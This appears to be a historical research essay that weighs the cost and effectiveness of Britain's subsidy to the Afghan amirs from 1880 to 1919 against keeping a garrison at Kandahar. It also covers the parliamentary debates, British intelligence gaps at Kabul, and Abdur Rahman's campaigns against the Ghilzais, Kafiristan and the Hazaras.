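| Period | Lakhs a year | Pence per rupee | Total in lakhs | Total in sterling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1883–93 | 12 | about 17½ | 120 | £875,000 |
| 1893–98 | 18 | 13.1 to 15.4 | 90 | £534,000 |
| 1898–1919 | 18 | 16 | 378 | £2,520,000 |
| Additions, 1916–19 | 2½ | 16 | 7½ | £50,000 |
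| Total | | | 595½ | £3,979,000 |

Thirty-six years of subsidy thus came to just under six hundred lakhs, or about £4 million. The March 1881 estimate in Hansard put the cost of the war's military operations at 1,862 lakhs, or £15.5 million at Hartington's rate. The subsidy cost about a quarter as much as the war in sterling, and about a third as much in rupees. The rupee figure is the better guide to the burden on India, whose taxpayers bore most of the war's cost. The Kipling Society's *The Great Exchange Question* explains that the rupee's purchasing power inside India had not varied much while its sterling value fell. The money spent on the war would have covered a subsidy of eighteen lakhs a year for more than a century.

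The exchange rate also explains why the official figure for the subsidy was about £120,000 a year in both 1883 and 1917, although the standard payment had risen by half. In 1883 ministers used the old book rate of ten rupees to the pound, at which twelve lakhs make £120,000. By 1917 the rate was fifteen rupees to the pound, at which eighteen lakhs make the same sum. The subsidy's actual value was only about £100,000 in 1883, at 20d. to the rupee, and nearly £137,000 by 1917, including additions to the standard payment.

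By 1881, however, the British had already spent the money on the war and could not recover it, so their choice at Kandahar was between leaving and paying for a garrison. Enfield gave the Lords an estimate by Sir Henry Norman, a former military adviser to the Viceroy, that keeping 20,000 to 22,000 men there would cost £1.4 million a year. Barracks and fortifications would cost another £1.6 million at the start. Over thirty-six years, the annual charge alone would have come to about £50 million, more than twelve times the subsidy.

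Norman's estimate was probably too high. Lord George Hamilton, a Conservative, pointed out that Roberts thought 13,500 men would be enough, which would cut the annual cost to roughly £900,000. Hamilton also argued that most of these soldiers would not be extra men, since India had kept 55,000 troops in Afghanistan during the war without appreciably enlarging its army. This is a serious objection, because the Government of India would have had to pay these men even if they had been stationed in Lahore or Bombay. But even if two-thirds of the smaller bill was money it would have spent anyway, the remaining £300,000 a year would still have been nearly three times the average subsidy. Local taxes would not have closed the gap. Colonel Browne, an engineer who knew southern Afghanistan well, noted that Peshawar could not pay for its own garrison in peacetime after 32 years of British rule, and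 he expected Kandahar to yield less than a tenth of what it cost to hold.

### What the sum leaves out

The £4 million covers only the regular subsidy from 1883. It leaves out the 41½ lakhs that the amir had received by March 1882 and the weapons that the British gave him and Habibullah. Nobody seems to have put a total value on the weapons.

The larger omission is the cost of defending the frontier. The Spectator compared the subsidy with the cost of an army at Quetta, but Britain had troops there before the war and kept them there afterwards, so it paid for both. By 1881 it had also spent 487 lakhs on frontier railways, about as much as the amir would receive in the first thirty years of the subsidy. The Government of India tried the same policy with the Khyber tribes as with the amir, giving them allowances to keep the pass open and promising to station no troops there while they did so.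 Adye describes how the British later built fortified posts in or beside the tribal territories, and by 1897 they were fighting a large frontier war. These costs can't all be charged to the subsidy, since a garrison at Kandahar would have needed railways and quiet tribes behind it even more, but the amir's twelve or eighteen lakhs never defended the Indian frontier by themselves.

Britain's promise to protect the amir could have cost far more than his subsidy. In 1885 a Russian attack on Afghan troops at Panjdeh, on the disputed northern border, brought Britain close to war. Twenty years later Lord Newton, a Conservative critic of the arrangement, reminded the Lords that the Prime Minister had recently said the problem of the British army was the problem of defending Afghanistan. If so, part of the army's cost should be added to the cost of the subsidy. Nobody can say how large a part, because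 Britain would have prepared for a war with Russia under either policy, and would have had more troops within Russia's reach if it had stayed in Afghanistan.

In some years the amir received nothing. Newton put the arrears in 1905 at about £400,000, or sixty lakhs, which is a little over three years' subsidy and covers nearly all the time since Abdur Rahman died in 1901. The British agreed to pay them once Habibullah had renewed his father's engagements, so these years do not reduce the total.

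### Cheapness and control

In an internal memorandum of October 1917, the India Office called the arrangement's record a vindication. It had good reason to be pleased at the time. A German and Turkish mission had reached Kabul two years earlier and failed to bring Afghanistan into the war. Habibullah had resisted strong pressure to join, including, according to Beattie's *Afghanistan*, from some of his close relatives. But the India Office was judging its own policy, and some of its own officials had thought much less of that policy.

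One of them, Lee-Warner, wrote in November 1902 that Britain claimed to Russia that it directed Afghan foreign policy but was "unable to direct or control it". In the passage, printed in COJS's *India, Muslims, and Oil*, he complained that the amir could play the two empires off against each other, and that if Russia had a just demand on Afghanistan, Britain could not enforce it. Newton said in 1905 that the Afghans accepted British money and counted on British help, but closed their country to British subjects and kept military posts along the Indian frontier as if they expected an invasion. The 1918 minutes in Qatar Digital Library's *Papers of the War Cabinet's Eastern Committee* record the committee's chairman saying that the amir had a handsome subsidy and had been loyal so far, but that he did not think the amir could be "implicitly relied upon". He also warned that border states had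 usually turned British guns against the British.

Defenders of the policy answered much of this by pointing to its purpose, which was to keep other powers out of Kabul without Britain having to hold it. The subsidy had not bought the right to travel, trade or build railways in Afghanistan, but Lansdowne regarded such things as wholly subsidiary. An amir who kept other powers out could be worth eighteen lakhs a year even if he was rude, secretive and protectionist.

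It is harder to show that the money kept other powers out. Nur Muhammad had said that Afghans would fight any invader, Russian or English, and an amir who believed this might have kept the Russians at a distance without a subsidy. The years from 1901 to 1905 are a better test, because the British stopped paying and Habibullah still did not accept Russian protection. Either he depended on the money less than The Spectator had supposed, or he was confident that he would eventually get it. He then renewed the old engagements in a treaty he had drafted himself.

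Newton thought this a poor return, because Britain had paid the arrears and got no better terms than in 1893. Ripon replied that the engagements had been personal to Abdur Rahman and had lapsed when he died, so it was "not a small success" to have them renewed. Ripon was right about the law, and the prospect of sixty lakhs must have helped persuade Habibullah to sign. But the government conceded in the same debate that its officials in India had hoped for more. The subsidy was enough to get an amir to repeat a promise that suited him, but it could not win the British any new concessions in 1905.

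The 1916 increase did not satisfy Habibullah for long either. In February 1919 he asked the British to secure written recognition of Afghanistan's complete independence as a reward for his loyalty during the First World War. An assassin killed him that month, and his son Amanullah declared the country independent. By April 1921 Britain was no longer paying the amir, as a minister confirmed in Hansard's *Amir of Afghanistan*.

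## The case that Britain needed its own men and troops in Afghanistan

On 3 March 1881, two years before the Government of India granted the regular subsidy, Lytton attacked the policy of paying and protecting an amir. He asked the House of Lords to declare that nothing in the government's papers justified leaving Kandahar. He was defending his own record, and spent much of his long speech blaming the war on Russia and Northbrook. But he also made an argument about protection that applied no matter who had started the war.

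### Protection without control

Lytton argued in the speech recorded in Hansard that no Afghan ruler could survive without foreign support, and that an amir whom Britain refused to support would turn to Russia. But supporting him would bring liabilities that Britain could not safely accept "without the means of controlling his conduct". Russia had undertaken in 1869 to seek no influence in Afghanistan. Lytton reasoned that if Russia kept out, it could hold Britain responsible whenever an amir wronged his neighbours, and that if Britain refused that responsibility, Russia was entitled to deal with the amir itself. He wanted a guarantee that was "not moral, but substantial and material", and thought a garrison at Kandahar would provide one whoever ruled at Kabul.

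Lee-Warner described the same problem in 1902, when he complained that Britain claimed to direct Afghan foreign policy but could not. Lord Dufferin, who succeeded Ripon as Viceroy in 1884, saw it too. The *Life of Lord Dufferin* praises him as a moderate who fitted neither school, and credits him with showing how one-sided the agreement of 1880 was.

Money was an uncertain means of control because a ruler could decline it. Lord George Hamilton reminded the Commons, as Hansard records, that Sher Ali had been so offended by his treatment in 1873 that he left £100,000 of British money in the treasury at Peshawar. Britain also could not recall money it had already paid. According to Hansard, it had given Abdur Rahman about 25 lakhs by the end of March 1881, before he had taken over Kandahar.

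Monthly payments were supposed to solve this, since the Government of India could withhold the next one. But in a telegram included in Qatar Digital Library's *Telegraphic Correspondence with the Secretary of State for India* (1902), Lord Curzon's government stated that Abdur Rahman had left nearly twelve lakhs undrawn when he died in 1901. That was nearly a year's payments at the original rate of one lakh a month, and it excluded the extra six lakhs for 1901, which were not yet due. An amir who could wait that long for his money would not have feared losing a month of it, although the British held the balance and he could have lost that too.

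The bargain was also likely to end with Abdur Rahman's reign. Ministers themselves called the subsidy personal to him. Curzon, Viceroy from 1899 to 1905, held that the engagements had lapsed when Abdur Rahman died, and invited his son Habibullah to India to negotiate new ones. Habibullah did not come, and the British had to send a mission to him.

A British garrison would have remained when an amir died or lost power, but a change of government in Britain might have ended it. Northcote complained in the Commons, as Hansard records, that the Liberals were letting a British election decide the whole of Indian policy. Lytton accused them of breaking his government's promise to support the Wali of Kandahar. Northbrook replied that the Wali's troops had mutinied within six weeks of Lytton's leaving office, and that the Liberals had inherited no policy at Kandahar they could continue.

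### Who would reach Herat first

Salisbury, a former Secretary of State for India and foreign secretary, feared that Russia would make Afghanistan a dependency, with Russian officers to train its army and a Russian force ready to support it. He did not predict a Russian conquest of India, but he thought Britain would become too anxious about India to oppose Russia anywhere else, above all at Constantinople. In the Lords debate recorded in Hansard, he said that "a heavy veil" would fall over Afghanistan once the British left, and that if they later tried to march back up the Bolan Pass, they might meet a much better army than the one they had beaten.

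In 1878, according to Roberts, the Russian war minister proposed moving the Army of the Caucasus across the Caspian and sending it to Herat in two columns. Roberts thought the Russians dropped the plan because they had barely established themselves on the far shore. By March 1881 they had broken the resistance of the Turkmens, on which Salisbury admitted he had once relied, and were building a railway. They kept advancing, as Salisbury had expected. Wheeler, in *The Ameer Abdur Rahman*, dates the submission of Merv, the oasis north of Herat, to 1884 and the first train across the Oxus to 1888.

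A garrison at Kandahar might not have kept the Russians out of Herat. Lord Chelmsford, a Conservative general who had commanded in the Zulu War, pointed out that the two cities were 400 miles apart, with little food or water between them. He thought Russia could take Herat at any moment. If the Russians came by Kabul and the Khyber, the troops at Kandahar would be on the wrong road. He preferred to let the enemy march the further 400 miles to the Indus and arrive with supply lines stretched across the whole of Afghanistan.

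Lytton gave a political answer. He expected British influence to spread peacefully from Kandahar to Herat, and Russian influence to spread there from Merv if the British left. Lord Derby, foreign secretary in the Conservative cabinet until 1878, asked why being close should matter so much for Russia and not at all for Britain. He also warned that no amir could last at Kabul without promising to recover Kandahar, and that Russia could then win him over by offering to help. Abdur Rahman's letters in 1880 give Derby some support, since the amir kept raising the question of Kandahar even when he badly needed British recognition.

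### The votes and the soldiers

The Lords voted the following night and passed Lytton's motion by 165 to 76. The Spectator dismissed this as an almost strict party vote in a house where the Liberals always lost. Lord Bath and Chelmsford voted with the government, and three Liberals deserted it. One of the three, Lord Waveney, had proposed sending commissioners to decide whether Kandahar should become a Crown colony or part of Bombay or the Punjab. Hartington had warned that a garrison would lead to this kind of annexation.

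The vote did not change the government's policy. Hansard records that on 18 March Lord Beaconsfield (the former prime minister Benjamin Disraeli) asked on what terms the amir would receive the city. The Commons began its debate on 24 March. According to a complaint in Hansard, the government produced important despatches so late that night that Edward Stanhope, who moved the Conservative motion, had no time to read them before he spoke.

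Stanhope's motion, which objected only to leaving Kandahar at that moment, lost by 120 votes. Hamilton said that he would have had grave doubts about a motion for permanent occupation. He wanted Britain to keep Kandahar until it was sure of the city's next ruler, to finish the railway from Sibi to the frontier, to promise that ruler protection against Russia, and then to leave. This proposal was more modest than Lytton's and easier to defend. Joseph Cowen, the Liberal who later questioned ministers about the subsidy, voted for the motion.

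The soldiers were also divided over whether to keep Kandahar. Enfield told the Lords that the government had published fifteen expert opinions, seven on each side and one from Stewart, who had changed his mind. Lord Napier of Magdala, a former Commander-in-Chief in India, wanted to keep the city, as did Roberts, Haines and most officers with recent frontier experience. Norman, Sir Garnet Wolseley and the Intelligence Department of the War Office were against it.

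Lytton complained that the opponents had no recent knowledge of the frontier, and that Wolseley had made his name in Africa. The complaint was fair, but Derby gave a reason to discount the frontier officers too. He said the army and civil service in India had supported every proposed annexation since the 1770s, because soldiers looked forward to campaigns and officials to new provinces. He did not accuse them of bad faith. Wolseley objected mainly to the cost, and was sure that no Afghan army could stop the British from marching back to Kandahar from Quetta. Chelmsford and the Intelligence Department went further and thought Kandahar was a bad position to hold.

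### Roberts's advice

Roberts agreed with Lytton only in part. He called the occupation of Kandahar vital, but in a passage from the published papers that Enfield read to the Lords, he also wrote that "the less the Afghans see of us the less they will dislike us". He thought that if Russia invaded, Britain would have a better chance of winning the Afghans over if it had not interfered with them in the meantime. Even at Kandahar, he wanted the British to make their presence "but little felt" and control only the foreign policy of the province's ruler.

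The government printed this advice in 1881, but Roberts seems to have written it in 1880, because he assumed that Kandahar would have a separate ruler, and the Wali gave up the province that year. Roberts was then in charge of the occupied capital, or had been until recently, and had seen what happened when British officers tried to govern Afghans.

Roberts's position was therefore close to Hartington's on everything except Kandahar. It is hard to see how the 13,500 men he wanted there could have gone unnoticed, when his force at Kabul had so quickly become a government. The Wali had held Kandahar on much the same terms as Roberts proposed, and his subjects had refused to pay him.

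### One agent at Kabul

After 1880 the British had no European officer at Kabul. They sent an Indian Muslim agent to the amir's court early in 1882. According to Hansard, Hartington told the Commons that London had left the agent's instructions to the Government of India. In August 1883 Hamilton welcomed the new subsidy and the decision to keep troops at Quetta, but said that Britain could reduce the risks of its alliance only through "reliable information from trustworthy agents in Afghanistan". He said it had to know how the amir was spending the money, and whether he was using British assurances to pick a quarrel with Russia.

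The agent was in a poor position to find out. In November 1904 the Hawera & Normanby Star, a New Zealand newspaper, printed a telegram from London quoting a doctor who had come from Kabul. He said that spying there was so complete that the agent was "practically a prisoner". This is one man's remark in a very short report, but Martin (1907), in *Under the absolute Amir*, also describes a spy system and the difficulty of getting permission to enter or leave Afghanistan.

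Frank Martin was the amirs' chief engineer for eight years and the only Englishman in Kabul for most of them. He was a useful witness, but he was unlikely to send reports to Calcutta because he worked for the amir. He was wary of displeasing the amir even before he crossed the frontier. At the British railhead in 1895, the chief magistrate of Kabul begged him for help to escape to Karachi, because he had heard that the amir might kill him. Martin worried that helping would be "a bad introduction" to his new employer. The magistrate went back to Afghanistan and made his peace with the amir.

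The British had seen before the war how little an agent in this position could learn. Lytton told the Lords that from September 1875 Russian envoys had come to Kabul one after another and met Sher Ali secretly at midnight, while the British agent did his business in open court. Officials at Peshawar knew the envoys were there but had to guess their purpose. The British found and read the correspondence with Stolietov only after they had occupied Kabul. In one letter, written from the Crimea in October 1878, three months after the Treaty of Berlin, Stolietov urged Sher Ali to pretend to want peace while preparing for war.

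That is good evidence for the forward school, although its leaders did not always handle it well. Salisbury told the Lords that Stolietov had set out the day after the treaty was signed in July. Northbrook corrected him, saying that Stolietov had left a month earlier, when the Congress of Berlin opened. Northbrook's date must be nearer the truth, because Roberts records that news of the mission's approach had reached Kabul by 13 June. Lytton treated Sher Ali as Russia's willing ally even though he had received at least one accurate report from inside Kabul, which the newswriter there sent in June 1878.

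The government often lacked information about Afghanistan after 1880 as well. In August 1881 Hartington could not tell the Commons whether the amir had begged the British to stay at Kandahar. During the First World War, while a German and Turkish mission was at work in Kabul, frontier officers questioned travellers. Qatar Digital Library's *File 3443/1914 Pt 4 'Persia'* (1916) contains a secret note on one of them, a Parsi electrical engineer named Modi, whom the Assistant Political Agent interviewed when he came down the Khyber on 29 May 1916.

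Three years later London had so few informants that it listened to a stranger in Edinburgh. History Today's *The 'Experts' from Afghanistan* describes how Ikbal Ali Shah, a disinherited Indian prince, wrote to the prime minister, David Lloyd George, in early February 1919, introducing himself as an aristocrat from near Kabul. He was soon giving advice on geopolitics. An assassin killed Habibullah that February.

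### The price of a resident and a garrison

A European resident might have learned more than the Indian agent, but the British sent one, Cavagnari, to Kabul in 1879, and he was murdered within six weeks. An officer in the capital could still misjudge the country around him, and Cavagnari's presence gave London little warning. On 5 August, when he was already at Kabul, Beaconsfield boasted at a banquet in the City of London that Britain had secured a "scientific frontier" for India. Northbrook quoted this to the Lords and added that the murder had followed on 3 September.

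A larger force could protect itself, but it would cost more. Salisbury, like Hamilton, expected to use troops already stationed in India, and he put the extra cost at rather more than £350,000 a year. Northbrook put it at £1.5 million, with perhaps another £5 million for barracks, fortifications and railways.

The money would have come from Indian taxes. Derby thought these taxes were already close to their limit, and pointed out that £8 million of India's revenue depended on an opium trade that China could end whenever it chose. He argued that Britain should not raise taxes to keep Russian agents out of India, because higher taxes would create the same discontent it feared the agents would stir up.

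Indian soldiers would have made up most of the garrison, and many disliked serving beyond the frontier. Lord Sandhurst, whose father had been Commander-in-Chief under Lawrence, said that recruiting had almost stopped in the Punjab and Madras. Napier suggested higher pay, but General Reynell Taylor, an experienced frontier officer, warned that the government would sooner or later try to cut it back to the ordinary rate and would revive an old and dangerous quarrel with its own army.

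### Griffin and the line at Quetta

Griffin, who had negotiated the bargain, was the most awkward critic. In a letter to The Times of 6 April 1883, recorded in Hansard when an MP read it out in the Commons, he wrote that the amir was "no more friendly than his predecessors were". He thought Russian intrigue was as active in Afghanistan as it had been under Sher Ali. He wanted a broad-gauge railway to Quetta and a fortress there strong enough to command Kandahar.

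According to Hansard, Gladstone, the prime minister, refused to adopt Griffin's view, and refused again when another MP pressed him the same day. He gave no evidence that the amir was friendly. Griffin knew the amir better than any minister, but had distrusted him since the negotiations of 1880. Griffin's letter is better evidence of how little anyone in London could prove about the amir than of what the amir intended. Within months the Government of India granted the subsidy anyway.

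Griffin had not asked for troops at Kandahar, however. The forward school's best example was Quetta. Lytton said that in 1876 the state of Kalat, where Quetta lies, was in open civil war and robbers held the Bolan Pass. The British sent Major Robert Sandeman with a strong escort, settled the quarrel between the ruler and his chiefs, and stationed troops at Quetta. The pass stayed open, trade recovered and the ruler's income grew. Lytton was praising his own work, but none of his opponents disputed the result. Derby answered that the British were at Quetta under a treaty, with the consent of the chiefs and people, and had no such consent at Kandahar.

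Over the next decade the British built up the position at Quetta and extended the railway beyond it. By 1895 trains ran to Chaman, close to the Afghan border. That autumn Martin rode from Chaman to Kandahar with an Afghan prince, some 500 camels and a crowd of attendants. The journey took four days, only one of which required a long day's travel.

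## Whether the amir or the British empire gained more

By 1895 Abdur Rahman had been taking British money for fifteen years, but he still would not let the British lay track on his side of the border, so the railway that Martin left at Chaman that year went no further. He allowed no telegraph lines either, although Yaqub had agreed to one in the Treaty of Gandamak. The University of Lucknow's *Abdur Rahman Khan* (2020) attributes both refusals to his fear of giving Europeans a foothold in the country.

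Some historians conclude that the amir gained far more from the British than they gained from him. Others argue that Afghanistan became a subordinate part of the British empire during his reign, regardless of what he kept out at the border.

### A bargain that suited the amir

Abdur Rahman gave up control over foreign policy that he could hardly have exercised. Sher Ali had been an active diplomat, but Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Afghanistan x. Political History* points out that Britain and Russia still settled the important questions between themselves. In 1873 they agreed that Afghanistan lay in the British sphere. WEHD's *Abdur Rahman Khan* argues that the new amir's interest lay in keeping powerful neighbours out of his kingdom, "whether friends or foes", and that Afghans would have supported no other policy. He therefore lost very little by promising to have no political relations with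 Russia.

Kakar credits Abdur Rahman with skillfully winning over both the British and the resistance leaders in 1880, although those leaders preferred Sher Ali's family. Abdur Rahman then moved against the men who had shared power with earlier amirs. Kakar writes that Afghanistan before 1880 was "a military and aristocratic republic" with a ruler for life, and a monarchy only in name. The sardars, or leading men of the tribes, took their districts' taxes in return for military service and governed there largely as they liked. Sher Ali had already absorbed their private armies into his own. Abdur Rahman also broke up the large regional governments and put smaller provinces under officials who answered to Kabul.

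The best evidence that this worked is that Abdur Rahman's son Habibullah succeeded him in October 1901 without a fight, which, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica, no Afghan ruler had managed since 1772. The amir had kept his sons in Kabul instead of giving them provinces to fight from, and had exiled or confined the chiefs who might have backed a rival.

The amir's autobiography, *The Life of Abdur Rahman*, presents him in a similar light, as a ruler who took what he could from two greedy neighbours and trusted neither. It appeared in London in 1900, in two volumes edited by his former secretary, Sultan Mahomed Khan. The chapters on his youth, exile and return rest on a narrative the amir himself produced in the 1880s. Some version of the autobiography was in circulation by 1895, when Wheeler devoted an appendix to it.

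Historians have been more doubtful about the rest, in which the amir explains his methods of government, discusses Britain and Russia, and advises his successors. Sultan Mahomed said he had worked from dictation, but he may have composed much of it himself. Amin Tarzi, who studies the Afghan courts, calls the book Sultan Mahomed's biography of the amir in his chapter of *Afghanistan's Islam* (ed. Nile Green, 2017). He also finds that Sultan Mahomed exaggerated elsewhere how much of the law the amir had made. The best-known remark about the British, that the railway to Chaman was like a knife pushed into the amir's vitals, comes from this doubtful part. The wording may not be the amir's, but he certainly kept the railway out of Afghanistan.

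### Money, rifles and soldiers

It is hard to say how much of the amir's income came from Britain, but an earlier figure allows a rough comparison. According to a British report of August 1869, printed in Qatar Digital Library's *Rebellion of Mohammad Yaqub Khan*, Sher Ali had just told his finance officers to set aside 39 lakhs of rupees from the revenue of the whole kingdom so that he could pay his troops on time. Abdur Rahman's subsidy was twelve lakhs from 1883, nearly a third of that sum, and eighteen lakhs from 1893, almost half. If the officers were counting in Kabul rupees, which were worth less than Indian ones, the subsidy was worth more than these fractions suggest.

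Figures for Abdur Rahman's total revenue are little better than guesses. Estimates circulating around 1900 put it somewhat above 100 lakhs, which would make the subsidy roughly a tenth of his income at first and perhaps a sixth later. Even a tenth mattered, because it came in coin that he could use to pay his troops.

The weapons may have mattered more than the money. Roberts records that when the amir visited India in 1885, the British gave him 20,000 breech-loading rifles, a heavy battery, a mountain battery, plenty of ammunition and ten lakhs in cash. The amir also hired English and Indian specialists to set up workshops at Kabul so that he could make his own arms. Martin ran these workshops in the 1890s.

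Abdur Rahman's army was probably not much larger than Sher Ali's. Most estimates give it between 50,000 and 100,000 regular soldiers. Kakar quotes one estimate that Sher Ali had about 80,000 regulars, and another that he had 84 regiments of infantry and cavalry and 300 guns. Sher Ali had therefore raised a comparable force with only occasional British help, but it had fallen apart by 1879, when Yaqub could not pay it. Abdur Rahman kept his army together for twenty years and gave many of his soldiers better rifles than the tribes had.

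### Wars against his own subjects

He used this army almost entirely inside Afghanistan. The Ghilzais, many of whom had joined him against Ayub in 1881, rose against him in the autumn of 1886. *The Advent of Pashtūn māldārs in north-western Afghanistan* (1973), a study that draws on British newswriters' reports, calls the rising essentially a reaction to harsh taxes. Religion also played a part, since one of the leaders was a son of Mushk-i Alam. The amir had quarrelled with Mushk-i Alam in 1882, when he imprisoned several of the men who had fought the British.

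The amir dealt with the Ghilzais partly by setting other Afghans against them. In September 1886 he had announced a tax on land that the Barakzais, his own tribe, had always held tax-free. He dropped the tax in January 1887 to win their support. The same study finds that the Durranis, the larger group to which the Barakzais belonged, were slower to help than Kakar suggests in a later book. Troops at Herat mutinied that summer, but the amir's generals had crushed the rising by the end of the year.

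In August 1888 the amir's cousin Ishaq Khan rebelled. Ishaq had been in exile with him at Samarkand and had governed the northern provinces since 1880 with little interference from Kabul. He was popular there and commanded a large part of the regular army. At Ghaznigak in late September, Ishaq's men broke one wing of the amir's army. According to the usual account, some of the amir's soldiers then rode over to surrender, and Ishaq took them for attackers and fled. He escaped to Russian territory, and the amir spent many months in the north punishing his supporters.

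British money and weapons had little effect on the outcome at Ghaznigak, because Ishaq's regiments were part of the same army. This support gave the amir a clearer advantage in the other wars. Encyclopaedia Iranica attributes his success largely to British money and weapons, but adds that this does not detract from his political ability.

Kafiristan was the last region to hold out. Its people, who lived in the mountains north-east of Kabul, were not Muslims, and the new border settlement with British India had left them on the amir's side. His troops attacked in the winter of 1895–96, when snow had closed the high valleys and made escape difficult. Tarzi quotes a message in which the amir's field marshal told one community that the government had no duty to force Islam on anybody and required only obedience, taxes and a road through their land. But most of the people converted, some under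 compulsion and some to avoid the poll tax on non-Muslims. The amir renamed the country Nuristan, "land of light".

### The Hazaras

The war against the Hazaras was the worst of the reign. The Hazaras were mostly Shia farmers and herders in the mountains of central Afghanistan, where several districts had never paid regular taxes to Kabul. In 1887 the amir wrote to some of their leaders that he would be ashamed before God if he distinguished between Hazaras and Pashtuns. His army occupied the region in 1891 and disarmed the people. The conduct of his soldiers and officials then provoked a much larger uprising in the spring of 1892.

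The amir got Sunni clerics to rule that the rebels were infidels, and he declared a holy war on them. Tribal levies and Pashtun nomads joined the regular troops, and Tarzi describes a propaganda campaign that encouraged them to kill and pillage. By the end of 1893 the army had crushed the resistance. Soldiers and dealers sold thousands of men, women and children as slaves in Kabul, Kandahar and other towns. The government gave much of the confiscated land to Pashtun settlers and let nomads take over the summer pastures. Many Hazaras fled to Quetta in British India, to Mashhad in Persia and to Russian Turkestan.

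Estimates of Hazara losses vary greatly, and most combine the dead with those who fled. Encyclopaedia Iranica describes "ferocious repression" and the exile of part of the population. The Hazara scholar Sayed Askar Mousavi thought that the campaign had killed or driven out more than half of all Hazaras, and many later accounts put the proportion above 60 per cent. Nobody can confirm these percentages, because there was no census. Kakar collects estimates of the Afghan population that range from 4.5 to 6.1 million, and the amir claimed 13 million in 1883. The higher estimates of Hazara losses may still be right, since whole districts, above all in Uruzgan, passed to new owners, and large Hazara communities grew up in Quetta and Mashhad.

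The government also tried to convert those who stayed to Sunni Islam. In 1893 it sent judges of the Hanafi school, the Sunni legal tradition that the amir had made official, into Shia districts. It banned the mourning ceremonies of Ashura, the most important in the Shia year, and in 1895 the amir approved compulsory Sunni teaching. He also abolished slavery that year, although according to Encyclopaedia Iranica the measure probably had little immediate effect.

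### British categories and British boundaries

Fuoli traces some of this hierarchy to the British. She accepts that the Government of India never formally ruled Afghanistan, but argues that it turned the country into a subordinate state within the empire, through ideas as well as money. British officials classified Afghans by tribe, ethnicity and sect, and chose allies on that basis, first in occupied Kabul and Kandahar and later when marking out the borders. In her view, the Afghan officials and chiefs who worked with them carried these categories into the amir's government, which used them as it annexed provinces and reformed its institutions.

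*Incorporating north-western Afghanistan into the British empire* (Fuoli, 2018) develops the argument for one stretch of border. Between 1884 and 1887, British commissioners marked the line with Russia near Maimana, a small principality that the amir had only just reoccupied. They dealt directly with local officials and minorities, bypassing the court at Kabul. Fuoli calls this an embryonic form of colonial rule, but she finds that the commission also helped the amir extend his authority over semi-independent districts. Local rulers who had balanced Kabul against Bukhara or Persia had less room to do so once Britain and Russia had agreed that these districts were Afghan.

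Fuoli has good evidence about the boundaries. Even Kakar, whose account centres on the amir, writes that the Government of India was largely instrumental in establishing them. Her claim about the categories is harder to prove, because Afghan rulers had long treated their subjects differently according to tribe and language. Encyclopaedia Iranica notes that Ahmad Shah, who founded the kingdom in 1747, deliberately taxed non-Pashtuns more heavily than Pashtuns.

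The amir's plan to settle Pashtun herders near the Russian border also came too early for the boundary commission to have inspired it, since British newswriters at Herat were already reporting on it in 1883, the year before the commission began work. The amir's tax officials divided people into Durranis and a residual class called *opra*, which, as *The Advent of Pashtūn māldārs in north-western Afghanistan* explains, put the Ghilzais together with Hazaras and Persian-speakers. A British official would have counted the Ghilzais as Pashtuns, like the Durranis. British maps and reports may have hardened such divisions, but the amir did not need them to know which of his subjects to favour.

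### The amir's courts

Tarzi gives a more favourable account of the reign and finds the amir's models in Islamic law instead. In 1885 the amir's government issued a manual of 136 rules for judges, each with his signed approval. It was the first attempt by an Afghan government to apply one code of law to the whole country. The manual told judges which authorities to follow when legal scholars disagreed, and barred most disputes more than fifteen years old. The amir also held up the Ottoman empire as an example in an 1886 pamphlet on how to build a strong army.

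Tarzi argues that the new courts gave some people protection they had not had before. Judges in the cities had to reserve up to a day a week for women's petitions, and in 1893 the government set aside an inn at Kabul for women who came from the provinces to appeal. When a woman from Herat complained about her husband, the amir ordered the chief justice to make him support or divorce her. The amir also punished both the seller and the buyer of a woman whose husband was abroad.

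Much of this evidence comes from the amir's own publications and from a court chronicle that his son's government printed, and both rulers had reason to show justice being done. But Tarzi reports failures too. In 1889 the amir complained that none of the previous year's twelve murders in Katawaz, a Pashtun district south of Ghazni, had come before a court. People there preferred their own customs, and after the amir's death customary law again became the main way of settling disputes. Tarzi also acknowledges that the amir relied on terror and forced exile and built a state in which Pashtuns stood above everyone else.

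Toriya doubts that the amir ever fully centralised the country, especially in the east. When the amir summoned the Khan of Lalpura to Kabul, the Khan wrote to the British for point-by-point instructions on how to behave. The Khan also took money from both governments. This suggests that at least one of the amir's chiefs relied on the British in Peshawar as well as on the amir.

### Bankers and traders

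Shah Mahmoud Hanifi, in *Connecting Histories in Afghanistan*, argues that colonial influence entered the country despite the Afghans' military victories. He connects this partly with knowledge; as Toriya summarises his argument, the British created the basic idea of Afghanistan as a single nation, and the amir used it to exert central control. The history of the name gives this some support. Kakar writes that outsiders called the country Afghanistan before 1880, while its inhabitants spoke of Khurasan and Kabul. Green finds no official use of the name in the region until the 1870s.

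Hanifi's argument about money, in Encyclopaedia Iranica's *India xxxi. Indian Merchants in 19th-Century Afghanistan*, is easier to test. Indian merchants, most of them Hindus, had long acted as the country's bankers. They lent small sums to farmers at planting time and larger ones to governments, and moved money between cities with bills of exchange. In 1841, during the first occupation, the British gave them a bigger role in collecting revenue. Earlier amirs had tolerated them and borrowed from them, but Abdur Rahman tried to drive them out. He could do this more easily because he received regular cash from India and depended less on the merchants' credit.

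He also took over much of their trade. In 1893 he gave the state a monopoly of all fruit exported to British India, and he charged very high duties on goods in transit. Oxus Society's *Indian Merchants and Peshawar’s Connections with Central Asia* describes how the Sethi family of Peshawar, who had good connections with the amir's government, sent tea to Central Asia by sea to avoid his taxes and confiscations. Their partners in Bukhara wired the proceeds to Moscow, and the money went from there to Bombay.

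Hanifi puts too much weight on one policy in tracing Afghanistan's extreme poverty in the twentieth century to the expulsion of these merchants. Russian railways were by then drawing Central Asian trade north, and would have taken much of it from Afghan caravans under any amir. The purge was also incomplete, since Tarzi finds many Hindus still working as accountants and traders. In 1893 the amir appointed three Hindus and four Muslims to a new commercial court at Kabul. But Hanifi is right that the subsidy affected more than the army. It allowed the amir to neglect people whose prosperity earlier Afghan rulers had needed.

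### Gains on both sides

The amir could use the British for his own ends and still strengthen their empire. The British wanted a settled state between India and Russia, and his efforts to make everyone in that state obey him served that aim. The Pashtuns he settled among the Uzbeks and Turkmens of the north were more reliable subjects for him, and they also strengthened the barrier near the Russian border. The British had an interest in his victories, though they did not direct his wars.

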